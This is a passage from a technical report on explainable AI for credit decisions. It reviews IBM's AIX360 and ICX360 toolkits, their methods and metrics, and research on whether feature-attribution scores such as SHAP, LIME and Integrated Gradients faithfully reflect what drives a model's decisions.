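IBM's researchers argue in their papers that collecting reasons takes little extra effort. Hind and colleagues (2020) cite Zaidan and colleagues, among others, for the claim that the extra time is negligible. But in the study by Zaidan and colleagues, three of the four people took roughly twice as long when they had to mark rationales, and the fourth took about four and a half times as long. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) also describes that result as a doubling of the time.

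In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues report more favourable evidence. They paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who had done at least 20 of these tasks took 29 seconds when they also had to copy out a supporting passage and 27 seconds when they didn't. Judgments were also more reliable when workers had to copy out a passage, even though the researchers ignored the passages in that comparison. Having to support an answer seems to make people more careful, which would help a bank even if it didn't use the reasons.

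These people only had to point at text in front of them. A loan officer who has to put a reason into words may need longer, and the officer who made an old decision may have left or forgotten the reason.

People also agree less about reasons than about decisions. In the film study, any two people gave the same verdict on 92% to 97% of the reviews. But depending on the pair, 40% to 80% of one person's highlighted phrases overlapped with the other's, counting even one shared word as an overlap. Some people marked about five phrases per review and others more than eleven. Four times, two people marked overlapping text as evidence for opposite verdicts. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

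This matters more for TED than for the method of Zaidan and colleagues. Their method lets a reviewer highlight eight phrases, but TED in its simplest form needs one reason per case. If an applicant has a low salary and heavy debts, one officer may record the salary as the reason and another the debts, which puts the two files in different classes. Even officers who agree may write "insufficient salary" and "salary too low", and someone has to notice that these mean the same thing.

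### Human reasons for a program's moves in Frogger

Researchers have also taught programs to give human reasons for another program's behaviour. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea of explaining a game-playing program's moves as if a person had made them. The program played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), the first version of the explaining program learned partly from artificial sentences modelled on players' comments.

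Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) used only explanations from real players in *Automated Rationale Generation*. The game paused after each move while the player explained it aloud. Sixty players produced over 2,000 explained moves, and a neural network learned to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence, such as one about moving right to avoid cars. Ehsan and colleagues say these sentences don't necessarily reveal how the playing program decides. They expect the sentences to make people more comfortable with the program, and suggest adding other kinds of explanation where people need more technical detail.

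In the first study, 128 people rated the generated reasons above randomly chosen human ones but below the best human ones. In the second, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One took as input only the area around the frog, which is all a program needs to play well, and the other took the whole board. People preferred the second version, by 48 to 15 when asked which made them more confident in the program. Its reasons sounded more like long-term planning, but they could mention things missing from the input of a program that used only the smaller area.

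Participants in these studies rated how well a sentence suited a move, including whether it helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did". But human players, not a program, had made all the moves.

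## Open-source toolkits that offer many kinds of explanation

No single method can produce every kind of explanation that regulators, loan officers and refused applicants want. IBM therefore collected eight methods in AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), the toolkit that includes the tutorial on applicant 1272, and released it in August 2019.

Arya and colleagues argue that no approach to explanation always works best, which is hard to dispute. Because it is hard to know which method suits which person, they drew a chart to guide the choice. They didn't test whether people who follow the chart end up with more useful explanations.

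### Choosing a method with the decision tree

The chart is a decision tree. The user first chooses between a fixed explanation and an interactive one that allows follow-up questions. AIX360 had no interactive methods, so all eight of its methods are on the fixed branch. The user then chooses whether to explain a dataset or a model. For a model, the user also chooses whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, and whether to use a post-hoc method or a model that explains itself or that people can read. Some branches end with a choice of the explanation's form, such as features or sample cases.

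| What to explain | Kind of explanation | Method in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Sample cases | ProtoDash |
| Dataset | Features | DIP-VAE, which learns high-level features of images |
| One prediction | Post-hoc, sample cases | ProtoDash |
| One prediction | Post-hoc, features | Contrastive explanations, with a version for images |
| One prediction | Reasons from the model itself | TED |
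| Whole model | Directly interpretable | Rule sets and weighted rules |
| Whole model | Post-hoc, surrogate model | ProfWeight |

Arya and colleagues describe three people at a bank that wants to keep its existing model. One is a loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation to approve a customer called Alice. The officer chooses the branches for explaining a model, explaining a single prediction, using a post-hoc method and explaining through samples. These lead to ProtoDash, which finds similar customers. If past officers had written down the reasons for their decisions, the officer could use TED instead.

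The bank refused Bob's application, and he wants to know what he could change. He follows the same branches as far as post-hoc, then chooses features, which leads him to the contrastive method. This method searches for small changes that would reverse the decision.

An executive wants assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in general. Choosing the branches for a post-hoc explanation of the whole model through a surrogate leads to ProfWeight. The executive could also train the rule learner on the model's predictions.

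In practice, a data scientist would usually make these choices for them, but the labels can mislead data scientists too. The toolkit's code groups TED with the "directly interpretable" methods, which there means only that it doesn't use a surrogate, so a model trained with TED can still be as unreadable as any other.

### ProtoDash: a few similar cases with weights

ProtoDash picks a small number of past cases to represent a dataset or a single application, and gives each a nonnegative weight. It adds cases one at a time, favoring those that are similar to the application but different from the cases already chosen, so it may pass over some of the closest matches.

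Suppose customer A has a similarity of 0.9 to the applicant, B has 0.85 and C has 0.5. ProtoDash picks A first, with a weight of 0.9. B is almost a copy of A (their similarity is 0.99), so adding B would be worth 0.85 − 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ −0.04. C has a similarity of only 0.3 to A, so adding C would be worth 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.23. ProtoDash therefore picks C, although B is much more like the applicant, then recalculates the weights as about 0.82 for A and 0.25 for C.

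A loan officer could easily mistake ProtoDash's weights for measures of similarity. IBM's online demonstration shows an applicant called Robert next to three past customers and lists their "similarity" to him as 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. If these figures are ProtoDash's weights, as seems likely, the second and third customers may be more like Robert than the officer would think.

The toolkit also scores how closely each feature matches. For feature *j*, the score is

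$$\theta_j=\exp\left(-\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where *x* is the applicant, *x′* is the past customer and σ is the feature's standard deviation. Robert owes 21% of his credit limit and the first customer owes 17%. If the standard deviation were 30 points, that match would score 0.88. The third customer owes 85%, which would score only 0.12.

Arya and colleagues call these scores feature importances, but the formula doesn't involve the model. Two customers can match perfectly on a feature that the model ignores.

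### ProfWeight: retraining a simple model on reweighted cases

ProfWeight starts with an accurate neural network and a less accurate simple model, such as a small decision tree. It attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of the network and measures each classifier's confidence in the correct label of every training case. For each case, it averages the confidence of the classifiers that are more accurate than the simple model and uses this average as the case's weight. It then retrains the simple model on the weighted cases.

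A case with an average confidence of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. The tree's training therefore gives less weight to cases that are difficult even for the network, and more to cases the tree might get right.

This can produce a better tree, but it is a questionable way to explain the network to the executive. The tree still learns from the real outcomes, and nothing in the procedure makes it agree with the network. The executive would be reading a good simple model of the same data, not a description of the network the bank uses. Rules trained on the network's predictions would be a better guide to what the network does, and the executive could at least measure how often the two agree.

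### The faithfulness and monotonicity metrics

AIX360 includes two metrics for feature scores. The first is called faithfulness. It replaces one feature at a time with a "base value" that is meant to carry no information, and records the model's probability for its original answer. It then puts the feature back and moves on to the next. The result is

$$\phi=-\rho(\theta,p)$$

where θ is the list of feature scores, *p* is the list of recorded probabilities and ρ is the correlation between them. The best value is 1, which means that the probability falls most when the metric removes the features with the highest scores.

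Suppose a model starts every applicant at a 10% chance of being a bad borrower, then adds 40 percentage points for heavy debts, 30 for missed payments and 10 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three gets a 90% chance. Each feature's base value is the absence of that problem.

| Feature removed | Feature score | Chance of "Bad" without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 40 | 50% |
| Missed payments | 30 | 60% |
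| Short history | 10 | 80% |

These scores get a perfect faithfulness of 1. If an explanation swapped the scores for debts and history, the value would fall to −0.93, so the metric can detect this error. But scores of 140, 130 and 110 would also get 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores or on any constant added to them. A perfect value therefore doesn't prove that the debts added 40 points, or that they mattered four times as much as the short history.

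A correct explanation can also get the worst possible value, −1. Suppose the model instead adds 70 points for heavy debts, missed payments or both, and 10 for a short history. The applicant's chance is still 90%, and the Shapley values are 35 for debts, 35 for missed payments and 10 for history. Removing either the debts or the missed payments alone changes nothing, because the other still adds the 70 points. Removing the short history lowers the chance to 80%. The metric returns −1 because the only feature whose removal has any effect is the one with the lowest Shapley value.

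The second metric, monotonicity, works in the other direction, starting with every feature at its base value and restoring those with positive scores from least to most important. The explanation passes if the probability keeps rising. In the first model, the probability rises from 10% to 20%, 50% and 90% with the correct scores, and from 10% to 50%, 80% and 90% with the swapped scores, so both pass. When every feature raises the risk, any order passes, so the metric can't distinguish a good explanation from one with shuffled scores.

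Arya and colleagues call both metrics proxies and human evaluation the gold standard, but people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Neither metric applies to explanations based on similar cases, rules or surrogate models, which are much of what distinguishes AIX360 from other toolkits.

### IBM's account of how companies used it

In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) describe the first two years of the toolkit they developed. They don't name most of the organisations they discuss, and they give few details that an outsider could check.

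Their strongest case is a semiconductor manufacturer that used a model to estimate the quality of chips during etching. Its engineers wanted a decision tree because they were used to reading them. ProfWeight improved the tree's performance by about 13%, and the tree's most important features included certain pressures and acid concentrations. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers that met the specification rose by 1.3%. People in this field rarely act on an explanation and measure the result. But the paper doesn't report how much yields usually vary, or whether anything else changed at the same time.

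Another company used a language model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was about 95% accurate, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. The company's experts rated about 80% of the contrastive explanations of these mistakes as reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations were. The experts also felt that the explanations showed that most of the mistakes were acceptable. That may be true, or plausible explanations may have made the experts more forgiving of errors.

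A financial institution tested the toolkit against four questions: which features matter most overall, which features drove one decision, what is the smallest change that would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. The toolkit had a method for each question, but it had also inspired some of them, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

ProtoDash, the method for the fourth question, can answer that question only if it searches all past cases, which the code in the credit tutorial doesn't do.

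The paper also counts IBM's win in the 2018 FICO competition as an impact of the toolkit, although the toolkit didn't exist yet. For AIX360, Arya and colleagues replaced the published rule learner's commercial solver with a faster approximate search, which on average gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and length.

By September 2021, people had downloaded the package 26,218 times, and 923 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it. The paper also cites the toolkit's adoption by LF AI & Data, an independent body that is part of the Linux Foundation. LF AI (2020) announced it as an incubation project, but AI Business' *Three projects move under the wing of the open source organization* describes this as a donation by IBM. The foundation's agreement to host the project is weak evidence of how many organisations use it.

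### Six toolkits compared

The 2019 paper compares AIX360 with eight other toolkits, and only AIX360 has a tick in every column. But IBM's researchers chose the columns, and one of them, "persona-specific explanations", refers only to what TED does. Parts of the comparison are also out of date. It shows InterpretML, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, as having no methods for explaining data, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* (2025) records that the toolkit's developers added a way to select typical cases in March 2023.

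| Toolkit | Main coverage | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| AIX360 | Datasets, single predictions, whole models, readable models, taught reasons | Code change around March 2025 |
| SHAP | Shapley values for many kinds of model | Release in May 2026 |
| InterpretML | Readable models, especially explainable boosting machines; also SHAP and plots of each feature's effect | Release in March 2026 |
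| Alibi | Single predictions: anchors, contrastive and counterfactual explanations | Unconfirmed for 2026 |
| Captum | Feature scores for neural networks built with PyTorch, including methods that use a network's internals | Unconfirmed for 2026 |
| DALEX | LIME, SHAP and plots of a whole model's behaviour | Code change around October 2025 |

SHAP and InterpretML are clearly maintained. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list releases on 4 March and 28 May, the second with dozens of fixes from many contributors. NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) lists a 14 March release of InterpretML that supports Python 3.14, a recent version of the programming language all six toolkits use.

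In early November 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* showed that DALEX's code had changed 15 days earlier, while AIX360's had last changed eight months earlier. AIX360 had 1,744 GitHub stars, almost twice as many as in 2021, but InterpretML had 6,695.

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* page still listed AIX360 without the "archived" mark that some other projects carry. According to Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the newest version, 0.3.0, added methods for data that change over time, a method that finds the nearest real case with a different prediction, and one that generates rules describing where two models disagree. A bank could use the last to see which customers would get different predictions if it replaced its model.

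Getting the older methods to run is the bigger problem. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page, which still showed that version in May 2026, lists Python 3.6 for the contrastive method, ProfWeight and SHAP, and Python 3.10 for almost everything else. Python 3.6 stopped receiving security fixes in 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *Trusted-AI/AIX360 issues and pull requests* shows several open requests from users for newer versions.

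The methods recommended for Bob and the executive need an obsolete version of Python and can't share an installation with the rule learner. The current SHAP library needs Python 3.11 or later, so it won't run in either setup. A team that wants feature scores or a readable model would do better to install SHAP or InterpretML directly. AIX360 is still useful as an overview of the kinds of explanation available, and for methods such as ProtoDash and TED.

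### ICX360: scoring and changing parts of a prompt

Most of these methods don't suit language models, which take a long text as input instead of a fixed list of features, and produce text instead of a single number or class. IBM released a separate toolkit for language models in November 2025. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the toolkit explains a model's answer in terms of the prompt, including any documents the user has supplied.

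Its main method, MExGen, extends LIME and SHAP:

1. Split the prompt into units, such as sentences.
2. Make altered copies by deleting some units or replacing them with fixed text, and run the model on each copy.
3. Turn each result into a number.
4. Use these numbers to score the units, with a modified version of LIME or SHAP.
5. Split the most important units into phrases or words, and score those.

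In step 3, the number comes from what Wei and colleagues call a scalarizer. If the model's probabilities are available, the number is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give its original answer to the altered prompt. Suppose this is −10 for the full prompt, −25 without sentence A and −11 without sentence B. Sentence A then matters far more to the answer. Many commercial models return only text, and for these MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

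Working from large units to small ones saves money because every altered copy requires another run of the model. In a document of 20 sentences with 15 words each, deleting every word once would take 300 runs. Deleting every sentence once, and then every word in the two most important sentences, would take 50. However, a sentence whose words have opposite effects may get a low score, and the method would then never test its individual words.

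One of the toolkit's examples explains a summary of a news story about the discovery of a human skull. The summary places the discovery in Shropshire, an English county that the story as printed never mentions. The story mentions Telford, a town in Shropshire, so the model presumably added the county from its training. MExGen can show which sentences made the summary more likely, but it scores only the prompt, so it can't show that part of an answer came from somewhere else.

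A second method, CELL, looks for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a way the user has chosen, such as making it contradict the original. Another language model suggests the replacement words. In the example, a model asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles answers "Airline". CELL replaces "way" with "price", and the answer becomes "$1,099". Finding this edit took ten runs of the model.

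The edit shows that the answer depends on the word "way", but it also changes the question. Someone who wanted to know why the model recommended flying and not the train would learn almost nothing from it. A contrastive explanation of a refused loan at least changes the facts without changing the question.

A third method uses the model's internals to score each token, a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

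SHAP and Captum also work with language models. Wei and colleagues object that SHAP gives every input token a separate score for every output token. For a 300-token document and a 20-token summary, that makes 6,000 scores. ICX360 instead gives each sentence or phrase one score for the whole answer. In their comparison table, Wei and colleagues also mark Captum as unable to explain a whole answer, although they describe in the text how it uses the probability of the entire output. Captum differs more clearly in needing those probabilities, whereas MExGen can work from text alone.

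Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tested MExGen on summaries and answers to questions. They report that its explanations can be more faithful than those of other available methods, including the model's own account of its answer. These results again come from the developers. ICX360's built-in test of faithfulness removes the highest-scoring units first and measures how much the output changes. This favours methods like MExGen, which also score units by removing them.

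## Whether feature scores report what drove the decision

Researchers test most feature scores much as ICX360 tests its own, by removing the highest-scoring inputs. They have also tested scores on models they deliberately scrambled and on models built so that they already knew what drove the decisions.

### Deleting the features with the highest scores

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should change quickly. For comparison, a second run can start with the lowest-scoring features.

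AIX360's faithfulness metric tests each feature separately, so it misses features that can substitute for each other. Removing features cumulatively avoids this fault. With the model that adds 70 points for heavy debts, missed payments or both, a cumulative deletion test removes both the debts and the missed payments, and the applicant's risk falls from 90% to 20%.

The main weakness of the deletion test is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph full of grey holes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the output may change for that reason alone. The test also fails when a model is overconfident. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that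 predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. For one set of boosted trees, whose probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, the test gave almost the same result whether they removed 3 features or 82, and whether they used SHAP or LIME. It therefore couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed retraining to deal with the unfamiliar inputs. The tester deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, so if its accuracy still falls a lot, the deleted pixels must have carried information needed for accurate predictions.

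Some popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, do badly on this test. Integrated Gradients gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone when they were selected using Integrated Gradients or a version of SHAP for neural networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for Integrated Gradients, even though the method's scores, like Shapley values, add up to the prediction.

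These results may reveal little about the network that someone wants explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the test measures a series of new networks, so it shows which pixels are informative in the dataset more than which ones the original network used. Suppose two facts in a credit file carry the same information, and the bank's network uses only one of them. A faithful explanation gives that fact a high score. When the tester deletes it and trains a new network, that network learns from the other fact and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation fails the test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone.

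*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation cuts a bird-shaped hole out of every picture of a bird, the network may learn to recognise the hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the test persistently favours blurry score maps, although blurriness has nothing to do with faithfulness. The test also takes a lot of computation. A comparison of eight methods in *Improving Feature Attribution* needed 120 rounds of training, which ruled out large image collections.

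### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. Randomizing all the weights erases what the network learned. If the saliency map still looks the same, it can't be showing what the trained network learned.

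Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation stays the same when the labels are shuffled, it can't depend on the relationship between images and labels. They compare this to getting the same explanation for a CT scan diagnosis from a model trained on real diagnoses and a model trained on randomly assigned ones.

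The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which applies the same idea to a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any trained model. An outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the label "bird", which probably helped make these methods popular.

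With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies sensitivity by the pixel's own value, so the image appears in the map whatever the network computes. Someone who judged the map by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network that had learned nothing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that a version of SHAP for neural networks does respond to randomised weights.

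Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. A program that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would also pass. Failing isn't conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used pictures that each contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object, and its map looked clearly different from the map for a random network. On these pictures there was no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided BackProp.

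### Models whose reasons are known

Another advantage of the pictures with several objects is that the experimenter knows what the network must be using. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose reasons were known, because each model used at most ten words. But models built to have a known reason usually have a simple one, and a method that finds simple reasons may miss complicated ones. Spieker and colleagues note that for a bank's real model, there is no list of true reasons to compare with.

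A partial substitute is to change something inside a real model and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of features and scored those features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. They then turned features up one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

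The three methods agreed fairly well with one another about which features mattered, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their scores had a correlation below 0.3 with the measured size of the effects, and averaged scores didn't predict the direction of the effects at all. In another test, the researchers made known edits to sentences. The scores identified the affected features with an accuracy of 0.792 when the edit added an emotional clause and 0.520 when it deleted the one emotional word, where 0.5 is chance.

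Some of this mismatch may come from the study's design. The methods explained a small classifier trained on the internal features, but the interventions measured the language model's output, and the two models may use the features differently. The result is still good evidence that several methods can agree with each other and all be poor guides to what a feature does.

### Two models with the same score

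Tests like these don't show whether a better method of the same kind would do well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can't reliably answer some of the most common questions about a model. Two properties define the family, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline:

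$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

A method is *linear* if it treats separate parts of a model separately. When a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a linear method must give each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Both properties have the drawback of tying the score to the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. For example, suppose two models each have one feature, *x*, and a baseline of 0. Model A is f(x) = 2x. Model B rises steadily to 12 at x = 4, then falls by 2 for each further unit of *x*.

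| *x* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 |

For an applicant with *x* = 5, completeness requires a score of 10 − 0 = 10 in both models. But raising *x* to 6 would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

Suppose an analyst sees only the score and has to say whether raising *x* would lower the output. Sensitivity is the chance of saying "yes" when it would, and specificity is the chance of saying "no" when it wouldn't. Bilodeau and colleagues count both for the least favourable model. If the analyst says "yes" to a score of 10 with probability τ, the answer is right for model B with probability τ and right for model A with probability 1 − τ. Sensitivity can't exceed the first figure and specificity can't exceed the second, so

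$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

An analyst who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do equally well, scoring one half on both sensitivity and specificity. Always answering "no" would do no better, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

By the theorem, this inequality holds for every complete and linear method and for any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart near a case. The proof shows that a model can have any score, however it behaves near the case, because changing the model elsewhere changes the score. For example, if model A gave 10 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 5, the score would be 0, although raising *x* from 5 would still raise the output.

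A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. The requirements may have had no effect, but that doesn't follow from the scores.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. When the baseline is the training data, one suitable past case is enough. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in one way near the case and be piecewise linear (made of joined straight segments) elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but the assumption fails for linear models, where the scores give the right answer.

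A worst-case result doesn't show how often real models behave like model B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 cases per network. They tested whether the explanations could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if changing the feature mattered much. They found the right answers by running the networks on altered cases. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and the gradient, which look only at the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on tabular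 data.

On images, every method performed close to chance. This is less worrying than it looks, because the questions were about single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. The results for tables matter more for lending, because applicants ask about changing one number on an application.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. For the question of whether a feature matters at all, they give a formula for how many runs are enough. If the output can't change faster than *L* per unit, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, then *n* runs at random points have a specificity of 1 and

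$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, a 1% change in output and a 5% range, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when several features can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

This method works if applicant 1272 asks whether a risk estimate of 75 would have been enough. The bank can change that number, run its network once and answer exactly. But the method can't answer "what drove the decision?" until somebody says what would count as an answer. Feature scores are appealing largely because they seem to let people skip that step.

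### Irrelevant features with the largest scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a logical definition of which features drove a decision. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They show that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

Their main example has four yes-or-no features and can be told as a story about a lender. The lender's program phones an applicant if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing. One new customer sends in all three documents, so the program doesn't phone. Being new didn't affect the decision, because nobody with a complete file gets a call. Each document did matter, because leaving out any one of them would have led to a call.

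If all 16 combinations of features are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.17 for being new and −0.12 for each document. Being new gets the largest score, though it is irrelevant here, because the Shapley value also averages over what the program would do with other combinations of documents. Three of the 16 combinations lead to a call, and all three involve new customers, so learning that a customer is new doubles the chance of a call from 3/16 to 3/8. But being new doesn't raise that chance for a customer whose file is complete.

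Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every yes-or-no function of four features except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the functions, at least one prediction had an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one. By their counts, this happened in about 10% of all predictions, which is a fairer measure of how common the problem is. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1.9% of the functions and about 0.2% of the predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant feature can get a score of exactly zero.

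Most of these functions are unlike any model that people would train, so the percentages don't carry over to lending. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values in explanations is "fundamentally flawed". That seems too strong, because a developer who wants to know whether the program treats new customers differently learns something true from the score of 0.17, even though the same score misleads a customer who asks "why didn't you phone me?"

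### The smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision

Marques-Silva and Huang favour reporting the minimal set itself instead. A set of features *S* guarantees the decision for applicant *v* if every possible application that matches *v* on *S* gets the same decision. The set is minimal if dropping any feature breaks the guarantee. An anchor is similar, but it holds for most of a random sample rather than for every possible application.

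A program can find one such set as follows:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's actual value.
2. Free one feature, and ask a solver whether any values of the freed features would change the decision.
3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat for each of the other features. Those that are still fixed form the explanation.

IBM's competition-winning credit rule refused an applicant whose risk estimate was 68. Both lines of the rule require at least 70, so an estimate of 68 guarantees refusal whatever the values of the other features. An explanation that holds only the risk estimate fixed is therefore exact, and it tells the applicant something useful.

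The same reasoning gives contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change could reverse the decision. In the story about the lender, any one missing document would be enough to reverse the decision. Every set that guarantees a decision shares at least one feature with every set that could reverse it, so a program can compute either kind of set from the other.

Most of the computation happens in step 2, where the solver has to rule out every possible exception. A person can do that by hand for a rule with two lines, but the credit data would give millions of combinations even if every feature were a yes-or-no question, and numeric features allow far more. Solvers can dismiss many combinations at once, and fast methods exist for some kinds of model, but Marques-Silva and Huang accept that the amount of computation is a drawback. The solver also needs the model's internals,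 so an outside auditor with access only to inputs and outputs can't use it.

"Every possible application" includes absurd ones, such as a person with no credit accounts and twenty years of credit history. If even one absurd application would change the decision, the explanation must add another feature to rule that application out, which can make the explanation longer than any real applicant needs.

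### Explanation methods that disagree

Most data scientists run several scoring methods and compare the results, rather than using solvers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

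The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed were concerned when explanation methods put different features at the top, ranked the same features in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. Differences in the scores themselves didn't bother them, because nearly all of them knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy scored as a reason to refuse a loan by one method and as a reason against refusal by another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across many kinds of model.

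In a further survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

LIME and SHAP can give the same feature different scores and both be correct, because they measure different things. For the small risk model with debts and missed payments, LIME could give debt a score of almost 50 and SHAP a score of 35. But both methods present their results as a list of the features that mattered most, so people have no way to see that the scores mean different things.

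*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might help if it makes a model close to linear near each case, since the methods give correct answers for linear models. But Xie and Al-Moubayed's results show that agreement by itself is weak evidence that the scores are correct. Patel notes that a dishonest developer can even build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP both give innocent-looking explanations.

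Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Patel explained the same predictions several times and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP. Patel then rounded people's ages to the middle of an age group before passing them to an unchanged income model. The model changed its classification for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept their classification while their SHAP score for age changed more than it normally does between reruns. The ranking of features hardly changed. Rankings may therefore be safer to report than scores, at least while the model stays the same.

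### Top reasons that change after retraining

Rankings are less reliable when a bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. A ranking is *faithful* if it puts the feature with the higher score in a given model first. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, which differs from the other use of "complete" for scores that add up to the prediction.

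The proof is short. Suppose salary and bonus carry such similar information that some retrained models rely more on salary and others more on bonus. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary, and a stable ranking has to keep salary first for every model. That ranking is unfaithful to the models that rely more on bonus. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

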